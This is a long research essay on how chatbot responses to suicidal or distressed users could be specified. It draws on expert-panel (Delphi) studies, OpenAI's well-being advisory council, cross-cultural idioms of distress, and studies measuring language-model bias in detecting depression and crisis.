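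Across all items, the two panels' endorsement rates had a correlation of 0.84, so items that did well in one panel mostly did well in the other. A correlation ignores the overall level, however. Two panels could differ by 20 percentage points on every item and still correlate perfectly. On some items the gap was much larger than that, as these first-round results show:

| Item | Young people | Professionals |
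|---|---|---|
| At acute risk of suicide, recommend tools with interactive features (e.g., a chatbot) | 65.5% | 20% |
| Recommend tools that allow direct contact with the treating clinician | 86.2% | 45% |
| Recommend tools for group contact with other young people who have suicidal thoughts or behavior | 51.7% | 5% |
| Recommend only online communities that let users report posts | 100% | 60% |
| Recommend only online communities that allow pseudonyms | 75.9% | 30% |

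Nineteen of the 29 young people and four of the 20 professionals supported the chatbot item. Both rates were below 70%, so the researchers dropped it without a second vote. The professionals' view is hard to interpret because the item described what a clinician should do "at a minimum". A member could have rejected it because they thought chatbots were dangerous for someone at acute risk, or simply because they thought interactive features weren't essential. The researchers began collecting items in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so many members may have pictured a chatbot with scripted answers. The vote is therefore weak evidence about today's models, but it does suggest that people who have looked for help online while suicidal place more value on a tool that responds to them than the professionals who treat them do.

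Bailey and colleagues suggest that young people would like to be able to contact their clinician directly around the clock, and that clinicians don't consider this feasible. Both may be right, but clinicians also have a personal interest in the answer because they would have to be available in the evenings. It is harder to see why 40% of professionals would object to a safety feature such as reporting posts. The researchers think some may have opposed recommending online communities at all, which would make a low score the more cautious answer.

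The vote on pseudonyms shows how little the panels influenced each other. Everyone saw both panels' results before the second round, but neither panel gained supporters. Assuming everyone answered the item, the professionals went from 6 of 20 in favor to 6 of 19, and the young people from 22 of 29 to 22 of 26. Support among the young people rose from 75.9% to 84.6%, passing the threshold, because three members had left.

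In consultation with a youth adviser, the researchers also withheld 49 items from the young people because the items required professional knowledge, such as how services work. They withheld no items from the professionals for requiring a user's knowledge. For safety, they excluded young people who had had suicidal thoughts more than once or twice in the previous two weeks. This precaution was reasonable, but it meant that nobody on the panel was in the state the chatbot item described.

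### Separate panels, a mixed panel or clinicians alone

The main argument for separate panels is that neither group can outvote the other. Krysinska and colleagues add that separate panels let researchers compare the groups' answers. In Bailey's study, for example, a single panel of 49 would have passed the item on reporting posts with 84%, hiding the professionals' doubts.

Paton and colleagues used this design to put people with lived experience on an "equal footing". Ten of them formed one panel, 19 mental health and suicide prevention professionals formed another, and 11 professional communicators, such as journalists, formed a third. A statement normally needed more than 80% support in each panel, so the panel of ten had as much power over the result as the panel of 19. The panels endorsed 70 of 106 statements. Researchers still controlled parts of the process, drafting the 99 original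 statements and deciding at a final meeting what to do with 25 unresolved ones.

Because every panel had a veto and only seven people remained on the lived-experience panel by the second round, two people could block a statement. More seriously, a guideline that needs every panel's approval tends to leave out the hardest cases. *Developing good practice indicators to assist mental health practitioners* (Biddle, Rifkin-Zybutz et al., 2022) asked 21 British practitioners and 22 young people how to talk with young patients about what they do online. Both panels agreed on 96 of 135 statements. But 81% of the young people thought it inappropriate to ask patients about this when they were acutely very unwell, while 53% of practitioners disagreed, so the guidance has no rule on it. Without a rule, a clinician can use their judgment, but a chatbot still has to respond, and its response will depend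 on its training.

In the study's comments, young people said they feared that questions could upset a paranoid patient or introduce someone to new ways of harming themselves, while practitioners feared missing a danger if they didn't ask. Some practitioners said they avoided naming particular sites and instead asked what the patient had come across, an approach that members of the young people's panel also favored. This could address both concerns, because the disagreement was partly about how to ask.

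This kind of exchange is the best argument for a mixed panel. Members see each other's reasons, and nobody has to decide whether a psychiatrist with depression belongs with the doctors or the patients. If the ratings are anonymous, a former patient's comment also has the same standing as a professor's. But the larger group can still outvote the smaller one, and people may defer to those they think know better. Paton and colleagues found such deference even between separate panels, especially among the communicators. Deferring can be sensible, but a rating based on someone else's expertise adds no independent evidence. A company can hold a mixed discussion and still count each group's votes separately.

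A company might ask only clinicians. They have training, answer to a licensing body, and have seen many more crises than any one patient has. A person who was psychotic may remember the episode poorly. Asking only clinicians also spares former patients from revisiting the worst time of their lives. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test of models' answers that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and covers users' perspectives in a separate section.

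That is a good choice for questions such as which symptoms suggest mania. It works less well for questions about how a reply affects the reader, and clinicians can't correct for problems they haven't thought of. In the British study, the young people proposed the statement that practitioners should encourage patients to think about how they might harm others online. All of the young people then endorsed it, as did 79% of practitioners. If the researchers had asked only practitioners, the statement might never have reached a vote.

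A company could give different groups more weight on different questions. Clinicians and researchers could count for more on whether it is safe to ask directly about suicide, and former helpline callers and chatbot users on whether being given a phone number feels like a dismissal. There is a stronger case for requiring every group's agreement on whether to alert relatives, because that decision involves a trade-off between lives and privacy, and clinicians, patients and families all bear some of the consequences.

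### Who chooses the experts and who pays them

An organization can influence a panel's answers by choosing its members. Gask (2026), in *Warts and all*, writes from experience as a psychiatrist in Britain's National Health Service who has recurrent depression. Gask says mental health providers love stories of grateful patients who recovered and are less keen to hear about disrespect or illness that doesn't go away. Gask was once told off at a meeting for using the words "chronic illness". A company that asked a hospital to suggest a former patient for its panel could easily get one of the grateful ones.

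Payments in the academic studies were small. Bailey and colleagues paid young people $30 per survey and gave professionals a $50 voucher at the end, while Krysinska and colleagues offered a voucher for 15 Australian dollars each round. These amounts are unlikely to change anyone's opinion about suicide. A regular fee from an AI company might have more influence, as might the wish to be invited back.

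OpenAI announced its own standing group in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company chose the members, many of whom it had already consulted informally. By June 2026 its list had six names, mostly researchers on technology and mental health or child development, plus a former pediatrician who had led a health foundation. An Ars Technica article from the launch, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, also named Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behavior and technology, who is not on the later list. OpenAI's biographies of the members give only professional credentials, so lived experience is not a stated reason for any appointment. The council is separate from the company's network of physicians, some of whom help shape and test its models' behavior.

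OpenAI says the council advises and asks questions, but "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The company says members helped decide which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of messages to parents whose teenager may be in distress. It did not say in the announcement whether members are paid, how long they serve or whether they may publish their advice.

The council and the company are known to have disagreed over "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman defended the idea in October 2025, saying that OpenAI is not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company briefed the council in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*,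 which cites the Wall Street Journal. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI kept working on the feature. When the Journal's report appeared in March, the company was aiming to launch in about a month, according to Futurism. OpenAI replied that it still believed in treating adults like adults but needed more time to get the experience right. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson also described the planned content as smut rather than pornography. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026).

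It isn't clear how much the council contributed to that reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors, and mentions that the company's age check had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The reports do show that unanimous opposition in January did not stop the project by itself.

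OpenAI was entitled to weigh that advice against other considerations. The council's members had relevant expertise on emotional dependence but less on how well an age check works, and their expertise could not settle how much freedom adults should have. The bigger problem is that the public learned of the disagreement from a newspaper about two months later. Other experts had neither the council's full reasoning nor a detailed answer from the company to examine.

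OpenAI has since accepted more open arrangements with other outside experts. In September 2026 it began working with a group of nine mathematicians, which it describes as independent in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, hosts the group. Its members are unpaid and plan to publish their recommendations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication for the outside organizations that assess its models' safety.

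A council on mental health could also have an outside host and the right to publish. Unpaid membership would suit it less well, because a salaried professor can more easily afford to give free advice than an unemployed former patient can.

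## How the expression of distress varies between cultures

People show distress in different ways, and a rule has to name the signs to look for, so even a panel that includes every relevant group can write a rule that overlooks some people. A depressed woman in Zimbabwe may tell a nurse that she is thinking too much (*kufungisisa* in Shona, the country's most widely spoken language). A chatbot instructed to look for sadness and hopelessness could respond to the same complaint with tips for worrying less.

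### Words for suffering and theories about it

Kufungisisa is an idiom of distress, a way of expressing suffering that members of a cultural group share and understand. The American anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idiom of distress" in 1981 in a study of Brahmin women in southern India. The women had few acceptable ways to complain about their households, and some expressed distress through fasting, worry about ritual purity or possession by a spirit. Idioms can also be new and urban. *Highly Sensitive Person* describes a café in pandemic-era Tokyo where people used that label to talk about their discomfort without needing a diagnosis. Because idioms come and go, any list of them in a behavior specification would soon be out of date.

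People also have theories about why they suffer. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman used the term "explanatory model" for a person's beliefs about what caused an illness, why it began when it did, how serious it is and what would cure it. Doctors have explanatory models too, as do patients and their families. A patient may blame her exhaustion on a debt, while her mother blames a jealous neighbor and her doctor blames depression.

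Kleinman also warned against the category fallacy, which means taking a diagnosis that makes sense in one culture, finding its symptoms in another, and concluding that people there have the same illness. Suppose Indian researchers wrote a questionnaire for *dhat*, a South Asian condition in which men attribute weakness and anxiety to a loss of semen, and gave a translation to men in Chicago. Some would report every symptom, but it would be strange to say they had dhat. *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain* cites the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere's point that many Western diagnoses would look just as culture-bound to people from other cultures.

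These differences create a practical problem for anyone writing screening questions. Selim (2010), in *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, followed up a survey that had used *bishonnota*, the literal Bengali translation of "depression". In the two villages Selim visited, hardly anyone recognized the word. When villagers heard a description of a depressed person, they called the condition *chinta rog*, or worry illness. Meldrum and colleagues planned their Torres Strait Delphi study because local people and health workers had found the existing depression and anxiety questionnaires unsuitable.

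The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, covers these differences under "cultural concepts of distress". It distinguishes syndromes (symptoms that tend to occur together in a particular group), idioms (ways of expressing suffering), and explanations of what causes suffering. A term can belong to more than one category. According to *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa*, the manual counts *kufungisisa* as both an idiom and an explanation, since people use it to say that they are suffering and also believe that too much thinking makes them ill. *Nervios*, a term many Latin Americans use for being vulnerable to stress, is mainly an idiom, and it can refer to anything from a bad week to a serious disorder. The Korean *hwa-byung*, or "fire illness", is closer to a syndrome. People who have it report heat in the body, a tight chest and a lump in the throat,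 and trace these symptoms to years of suppressed anger.

A table that converts each idiom into a diagnosis would fail because the same word can mean different things. *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries*, a study of pregnant women and new mothers in rural Mali, found that *hamin* can mean either a symptom of *dusukasi* (the crying heart) or a separate anxiety syndrome, depending on how long the trouble has lasted and what else is happening. It would be safer for a specification to tell the model to ask what the word means to the user and then keep using the word. The model can still use medical terms as well. *Still Standing Inside* cites experience in Nepal, where many people associate trauma with bad karma. Using local idioms alongside an explanation of post-traumatic stress seemed to reduce the shame that patients felt.

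### What differs and what does not

In 2017 Emily Haroz and colleagues reviewed 138 qualitative studies in which people from 77 nationalities and ethnic groups described depression. Of the 15 features that came up most often, seven were among the official criteria for major depression, such as low mood and tiredness. The others included loneliness, crying, anger and general pain. People rarely mentioned two of the official criteria, poor concentration and being physically slowed down or agitated. A model that has learned only the diagnostic checklist would recognize much of what people say about depression, but it might miss depression in a man who describes anger, loneliness and back pain.

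According to an old generalization, people express depression through psychological symptoms in the West and bodily symptoms in Asia. Some studies support this. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, cite one in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. They also note that the pattern depends on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires.

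In 1999, Gregory Simon and colleagues examined 1,146 patients with major depression at 15 primary care centers in 14 countries. Overall, 69% had come to the doctor with only bodily complaints, and the share ranged from 45% to 95% between centers. But when asked directly about psychological symptoms such as low mood, only 11% denied having any, and this figure did not differ significantly between centers. Bodily complaints were common everywhere. Centers varied most in whether patients mentioned psychological symptoms without being asked, and patients were less likely to do so at clinics where they had no regular doctor. Selim found the same pattern in Bangladesh, where villagers first described worry illness in bodily terms and then mentioned sadness as the conversation continued.

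Because a chatbot usually has no history with the user, depressed people in Ohio as well as in Dhaka are likely to begin by mentioning headaches and tiredness. But typing to a machine may be less embarrassing than talking to a doctor, so users might mention their mood sooner than Simon's patients did.

### The case for one standard everywhere

Universalists hold that depression, psychosis and suicidal crises are the same conditions everywhere and that only the vocabulary differs. They can point to population surveys. *Cross-national epidemiology of DSM-IV major depressive episode* (Bromet, Andrade and colleagues, 2011) compared 18 countries and found that an average of 5% to 6% of adults had had a depressive episode in the past year, in richer and poorer countries alike. Women were about twice as likely as men to have had one.

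Treatments can also work across cultures. In a 2016 trial of Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench, lay health workers offered problem-solving therapy, a method from Western psychology, to people with what is locally called kufungisisa. Six months later, about 14% of those patients had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those who received usual care. The therapy's success suggests that kufungisisa is related to the conditions Western clinicians treat.

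Universalists also make a moral argument. If a model takes a wish to join a dead parent less seriously in one language than in another out of respect for the local culture, some users get less protection against suicide without having asked for that kind of respect.

The surveys have a flaw: interviewers asked the same questions in every country, so they could find only the depression those questions describe. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* reports the same flaw in research on post-traumatic stress outside North America and Europe, most of which measured symptoms from Western manuals without checking whether they mattered locally. The averages also hide how much rates varied between countries, from about 2% in Japan to 10% in Brazil. Japanese people may be depressed less often or less willing to tell an interviewer about it, but the survey results alone don't show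 which.

Even a company that accepted most of the universalist case would have to allow for idioms. Its model should take a stated suicide plan equally seriously in every language. Idioms matter earlier in the conversation, when a user mentions nerves or a heavy heart and the model has to work out whether the remark points to suicidal thoughts.

### Asking instead of guessing

Clinicians face the same problem, and the DSM includes a tool for it, the Cultural Formulation Interview, which has 16 questions in four parts. In the first part, the clinician asks how the patient would describe the problem to family or friends and what troubles the patient most about it. The second part covers causes, stress, support and whether the patient's background makes the problem better or worse. The third covers what the patient has already tried, including healers and religious help, and what got in the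 way of getting help. In the fourth, the clinician asks what kind of help the patient wants and whether the patient is worried that they and the clinician might misunderstand each other.

In 2017, Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues reported a six-country field trial of the Cultural Formulation Interview with 318 patients and 75 clinicians. Both groups found it acceptable and useful. Clinicians were less convinced that it was practical in a busy clinic, but their ratings improved after their first interview, and later interviews took less time. The trial had no comparison group and didn't measure whether patients recovered faster, so it shows that people are willing to use the interview but not how much it helps.

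There is better evidence that asking about culture can change a diagnosis. A consultation service in Montreal used the DSM's earlier outline for cultural assessment to reexamine 323 patients, most of them immigrants or members of minorities. The consultants changed the diagnosis to a nonpsychotic disorder for 34 of the 70 patients referred with a psychotic disorder, and found a psychotic disorder in 12 of the other 253. Nobody checked the new diagnoses against an independent standard, but if they were right, the referring doctors had wrongly diagnosed psychosis far more often than they had missed it.

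A chatbot could borrow several of these questions:

- What do you call this when you talk to people close to you?
- What worries you most about it?
- What do you think is causing it, and does your family see it the same way?
- What have you tried, and what kind of help would you want now?

The model shouldn't ask all 16 questions. Someone who has typed two lines at midnight won't sit through an intake interview, and someone in immediate danger needs a question about safety first. The model also can't interview a relative, as clinicians can with a separate version of the tool, or notice when a person's account doesn't match how they look.

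### Three hard cases

The Italian panel's table can serve as a simple specification, in which a chatbot should respond to suicidal ideation with emergency contacts and to psychotic symptoms by suggesting a mental health professional. Each of the following messages is hard to handle with this specification.

Suppose a widow tells a chatbot, "My husband died in March. Last night he called my name from the kitchen." Hearing voices is a standard sign of psychosis, so a model that follows the table would probably suggest a professional. But the experience is common among widowed people, and in some communities a visit from the dead is welcome or even expected. In 1971 the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees published interviews with 293 widowed people. Almost half had sensed their dead spouse in some way, and about 13% had heard the spouse's voice. Most of those who had these experiences had never told anyone,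 and a chatbot that treats the voice as a symptom gives this widow a reason not to mention it again.

Treating such experiences as always normal would be just as risky. The husband's voice may be telling her to join him, or she may have stopped eating since she began hearing it. The model can find out by asking what the voice says and how she feels when she hears it. If it tells her to die, or if she wants to be with him, the rule for suicidal thoughts applies, whatever her tradition teaches about the dead.

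A user who writes "My heart is tired" hasn't mentioned sadness, a wish to die or anything else on the panel's list. A model might recommend rest and miss a severe depression, which Simon's patients usually acknowledged when asked. It might also miss heart disease. Or it might wrongly assume that the user is depressed, perhaps because the message is in Bengali or Bambara and the model has learned that speakers of those languages express sorrow through the body. It would then suggest breathing exercises even to someone with anemia.

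The specification should have the model address physical symptoms first. Chest pain or breathlessness calls for urgent medical advice. If the user has neither, the model can ask how long the symptoms have lasted, what else has changed and whether something is troubling the user. A direct question about suicide makes sense if the answers suggest despair, but it would be a strange reply to the first message.

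A user who writes "My cousin's wife put a curse on me. Since then I can't sleep or work" could have a delusion of persecution, or could be expressing an ordinary explanatory model, Kleinman's term for how a person understands their illness. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) uses this idea to study how Arabic-speaking users of X discuss mental health, and it allows for spiritual and relational explanations of illness alongside medical ones. If an AI model calls the belief a symptom, the user may take this as an insult to their religion and leave. If it simply agrees, it may overlook that the user has stopped taking insulin, is paying a healer who beats patients, or intends to hurt the cousin's wife.

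People who share a belief may be the best judges of whether someone's version of it is abnormal. *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators with delusion-like ideas, reports that their own teachers recognized some of these ideas as abnormal. It argues that members of a group can sometimes tell the difference when clinicians can't. A chatbot can't consult the user's imam, but without saying whether curses exist, it can ask whether other people who believe in them think this is one. It can also ask what the user has done about it and whether anyone is in danger.

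Some models direct users to help less often when the user has a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and 30 invented users, each with one version who had a delusion and one who did not. Once the users began to talk about harming themselves or others, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed them to help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user had a delusion.

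The researchers then had the weaker models check for delusions before each reply. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who had none, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusions. The invented delusions concerned conscious AI, emotional dependence on a chatbot and spiritual missions, so the study doesn't show how any of the models would respond to someone who says they are cursed. The spiritual delusions did lead to the most harmful replies.

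### How models perform across languages

The message about the tired heart has a close equivalent in an experiment by Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy, with no mention of sadness. The models had to rate from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist. The 800 answers gave these averages:

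| Model | Rating | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | How depressed | 68 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | Recommend a therapist | 81 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | How depressed | 63 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Recommend a therapist | 70 | 46 |

GPT-4o rated the friend about equally depressed in both languages but was less likely to suggest a therapist in Chinese. DeepSeek rated depression at exactly 40 every time the prompt was in Chinese, which looks more like a fixed response than an assessment of the friend. Because the models were instructed to answer like a person who had grown up in China or the United States, the results show how they imitate a friend, and their own advice to a user might be different.

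Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, varied the language of the text rather than assigning a nationality. They had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort social media posts into four levels of depression, once in English and once in Chinese translation. Overall accuracy hardly differed between languages. GPT-4o was right 45% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, which is poor in both. But both models rated posts too low more often in Chinese, which a company comparing only accuracy would have missed. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English, and for Qwen the figures were 46 and 17. The difference between languages was largest for moderate and severe posts, where rating depression too low does the most harm.

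If people in a culture tend to hold back about their feelings, an open statement of despair from one of them should be treated as a stronger sign of distress, so sensitivity to Chinese norms doesn't justify the lower ratings. Xu and Hu suggest that the ratings were lower because the models absorbed attitudes to mental illness along with the language. On a questionnaire about whether seeking help would make them feel inferior, both models gave more stigmatizing answers in Chinese.

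Translation can also make distress harder for models to detect. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven older models on eight collections of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They then translated the posts into English and back and ran the tests again. Scores generally fell. They report that the loss varied by language, but with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) fell by exactly 0.07 in all eight collections. Such a uniform drop is surprising across such different languages and is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) starts from the observation that general-purpose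 models often miss the proverbs and metaphors in which Nigerians express distress.

Crisis tests have often left such users out. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models only with English messages, and even in English some models gave replies that didn't suit the user's location.

### When models know too much about a group

Sakai and colleagues tested whether models had learned the supposed difference between East and West. They asked GPT-4o and four small open models to play a depressed person from one of six countries and choose that person's symptoms from a list of 14. In English, the expected pattern of more bodily symptoms for Japanese, Chinese and Indian characters appeared in 3 of 30 test settings. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the models closer to that pattern in 15 of 30. The models mostly picked tiredness and low mood for characters from every country, and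 in English they almost never picked suicidal thoughts.

Sakai and colleagues treat this as a failure, but it may be fortunate, because a model that had learned the pattern well might assume that a Japanese user's depression must show up as bodily symptoms and stop asking about other symptoms. The researchers themselves mention that the pattern may depend on the situation, and Simon's figures support that possibility.

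Models do make such assumptions about other groups. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of 1,307 posts about distress or suicidal thoughts whose writers hadn't mentioned their identity. Six models answered every version. They recognized suicide risk and offered crisis lines at almost the same rate regardless of the stated identity, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected a problem.

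However, the models' explanations for the distress changed. In one post, the writer was worried about rent, surgery and a relationship. One model mentioned financial worries when the added sentence identified the writer as White, but mentioned the stress of "your immigration status" instead when it identified the writer as an immigrant. Gemini-3.8-Flash blamed immigrants' distress on their being immigrants in 14% of its answers to one set of posts and 34% of its answers to another. Yet the six models offered immigrants a resource specific to their situation less than 3% of the time. Another AI model did most of the scoring, and a researcher who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 49.

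In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 Americans judge the distress in 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, including ones for veterans, fathers and nonbinary people. Raters who belonged to the group and knew the source agreed with the group's overall judgment only slightly more often than outsiders who had just the text. AI models were further off than the outsiders. When a community saw little or no distress in a post, the open models agreed only 31% to 44% of the time and mostly rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also exaggerated distress in these cases, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Telling a model which group a post came from reduced the exaggeration but sometimes made the model underrate distress instead.

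Instructions on how to respond worked better in the study by Goel and colleagues. They worked with a clinician to write a prompt that told the models how to acknowledge what a person said, check for immediate danger and guide them to support. With this prompt, the share of answers that blamed distress on a marginalized identity fell below 1%, and at least 93% of replies to suicidal posts included crisis resources. The models also mentioned identity less often overall. That suits the writer who was worried about rent, but a user who is afraid of deportation may have to mention that fear twice before the model addresses it.

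## The same questions put to panels in different countries

A company that offers one chatbot worldwide has to decide whether to answer a suicidal user in São Paulo the same way as one in Shanghai. The closest available test comes from guidelines for the public. Since 2008, researchers have asked Delphi panels in English-speaking countries, Asia and Latin America to rate overlapping lists of actions a friend, relative or colleague might take to help a suicidal person. Mental Health First Aid, the training program that Jorm co-founded, uses the results in its courses.

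The researchers rely on panels because nobody can run a trial. As Jorm, Ross and Colucci (2018) point out in *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions*, a trial would have to assign relatives at random to say and do particular things to someone who is suicidal.

### A lay helper and a chatbot

In *Mental Health First Aid guidelines for helping a suicidal person* (2010), Colucci, Kelly and colleagues told their Indian panel that first aid lasts until professional help arrives or the crisis passes, and that it doesn't include counseling or therapy. The helper may be an acquaintance with no part in the person's life before or afterward. A chatbot is in a similar position. It has no license, no medical records and no treatment to offer, and often the best it can do is bring in someone else.

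A helper in the room can see that someone is drunk, stay the night, lock away the pills or drive them to a hospital. Most helpers also share a language and a town with the person, and many know the family. A chatbot has only the text, but it is available at any hour, and some users will tell it things because nobody is looking at them. A neighbor's clumsy question hurts one person, while a chatbot may repeat the same question to everyone who types something similar.

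Advice about what to say therefore suits chatbots better than advice about what to do, though some of it is still awkward. Panels in every country that Jorm and colleagues compared wanted the helper to say that they care about the person, and it is debatable whether a chatbot can honestly say this.

### The studies

In *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2020), 56 people in China rated 141 items from the English-language guidelines. Half were hotline operators, 23 were mental health professionals, and only five had lived experience or were carers. The panel endorsed 140 items in the first round. The remaining item got 71% in that round and passed in the second. It advises helpers who can't bring themselves to ask about suicidal thoughts to find someone who can. The panel also endorsed all 11 items the researchers wrote from its comments,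 such as one about asking whom the person lives with.

Such complete agreement may show that Chinese experts share the views of English-speaking ones, or it may reflect who was on the panel. Everyone came from Shanghai, Beijing or Jiangsu, all but two had been to university, and the operators worked for two hotlines. Many had therefore probably learned the same advice.

For a Brazilian study also titled *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines*, Requena, Cerqueira and colleagues (2022) formed a single panel of 40 health professionals, 14 volunteers from suicide prevention organizations and six people whose only expertise was lived experience. The panel kept 123 of 161 items (76%) and adopted 22 of the 47 new ones. Many of the new items concern family and friends. Two concern the helper, who may need psychological support afterward and needs to know how to avoid feeling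 guilty if they can't help.

Encina-Zúñiga, Rodante and colleagues (2023), in *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for suicide risk*, used two panels for Argentina and Chile. By the second round, 25 professionals from both countries and 18 people with lived experience, all from Chile, were still taking part. Both panels had to support an item for it to be accepted, and 189 items met this requirement. The researchers count 139 of these as English-derived and 50 as local suggestions, but their round-by-round figures add up only if the 139 include 11 items that the team itself wrote for the first round. In that case, the panels accepted 128 of the 168 English items, or 76%, the same share as in Brazil. Ten of the local items form a new section on older people, with warning signs such as growing isolation and giving away valued possessions.

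The earlier Asian studies surveyed panels of professionals with questionnaires in English. Colucci and colleagues followed their Indian study with studies of the same title in the Philippines (2010) and Japan (2011). De Silva, Colucci and colleagues (2016) surveyed 14 professionals in Sri Lanka for *Suicide first aid guidelines for Sri Lanka*. Chandrasiri, Fernando and colleagues (2021) later adapted the English-language guidelines for Sri Lanka with help from patients and caregivers as well as professionals. The newest study in the series is *Co-developing suicide prevention guidelines for Pakistan*.

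Indigenous Australians have had their own guidelines since Hart, Jorm and colleagues (2009) published *Mental health first aid for Indigenous Australians*. Armstrong, Ironfield and colleagues (2018) revised the suicide guidelines in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines*, working with 27 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander professionals who had all also encountered suicidal thoughts or behavior in their personal lives.

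| Country or group | Panelists in round 1 | Language of the items | Threshold in round 1 | Items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56 | Chinese | 80% | 152 of 152 |
| Brazil | 60 | Portuguese | 80% | 145 of 208 |
| Argentina and Chile | 49 | Spanish | 80% of each panel | 189 of 241 |
| Sri Lanka (2016) | 14 | English | 80% | 304 of 531 |
| India | 30 | English | 80% | 71 of 168 |
| Philippines | 34 | English | 80% | 102 of 186 |
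| Japan | 32 | English | 70% | 56 of 176 |
| Indigenous Australians (2018) | 27 | English | 90% | 172 of 301 |

### Why the last column is misleading

The Indian panel accepted 42% of its items and the Chinese panel accepted all of them, but the two panels rated different kinds of lists, so the gap doesn't mean that Indian experts were more skeptical. The questionnaire for India, Japan and the Philippines was developed from one that included every piece of advice researchers could find, even contradictory advice. English-speaking panels had endorsed only 30 of the original 114 items. The lists for China, Brazil, Argentina and Chile came from finished guidelines, so English-speaking experts had already removed the advice they rejected.

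Even the translated lists differed. The Latin American panels rejected several items about adolescents, but none of the seven sections of the Chinese questionnaire dealt with that topic. The Chinese panel might have rejected those items too if it had seen them.

The panels also decided in different ways. In Argentina and Chile, either panel could block an item. In Brazil, six people with only lived experience voted alongside 54 others, and the threshold for the second round was lower, at 75%.

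Another difficulty is that people from different countries use rating scales differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen and colleagues compared more than 5,000 high school students and found that those in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than those in the United States and Canada. In a 2006 study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing reported a similar pattern in East Asia and a stronger tendency to agree in Spanish-speaking countries. She also found that people chose middle answers more often when a questionnaire was in English than when it was in their own language.

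In the suicide studies, the middle option is "don't know/depends", and it counts against an item. Colucci and colleagues got so many of these answers in Japan that they lowered the threshold from 80% to 70%. They contrast this with earlier work among Indigenous Australians, where researchers raised the threshold to 90% because participants agreed with most items. Armstrong and colleagues found the same tendency to agree. On items also used in the study for the general guidelines, their panel's average endorsement rate was 85%, compared with 78% for that study's professionals and 81% for its participants with lived experience.

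A different threshold for each country is a crude correction. A Japanese psychiatrist who ticks "depends" may be hedging out of politeness, may be unsure what an English phrase implies, or may mean that the right action depends on the case. The third possibility matters most to someone writing rules for a chatbot, because the rule should then state what the action depends on. General findings about how people in different countries use rating scales also don't predict how a particular panel will vote. The Chinese panel hardly used the middle of the scale enough to get a single item rejected, while the panels in Argentina and Chile, where respondents are expected to agree readily, rejected about a fifth of the original list.

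### What the panels agreed on

Jorm and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing endorsement rates item by item. They used six studies with eight panels: two from English-speaking countries, one each from Sri Lanka, Japan, India and the Philippines, and two made up of professionals and advocates in refugee and immigrant mental health. They calculated the correlation between the rates for each pair of panels, which isn't affected by one panel giving generally lower ratings.

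All the correlations were 0.60 or higher. The English-speaking panels agreed most with the refugee and immigrant panels (above 0.8) and least with the Asian ones (0.60 to 0.79). The India and Philippines panels agreed closely with each other (0.87).

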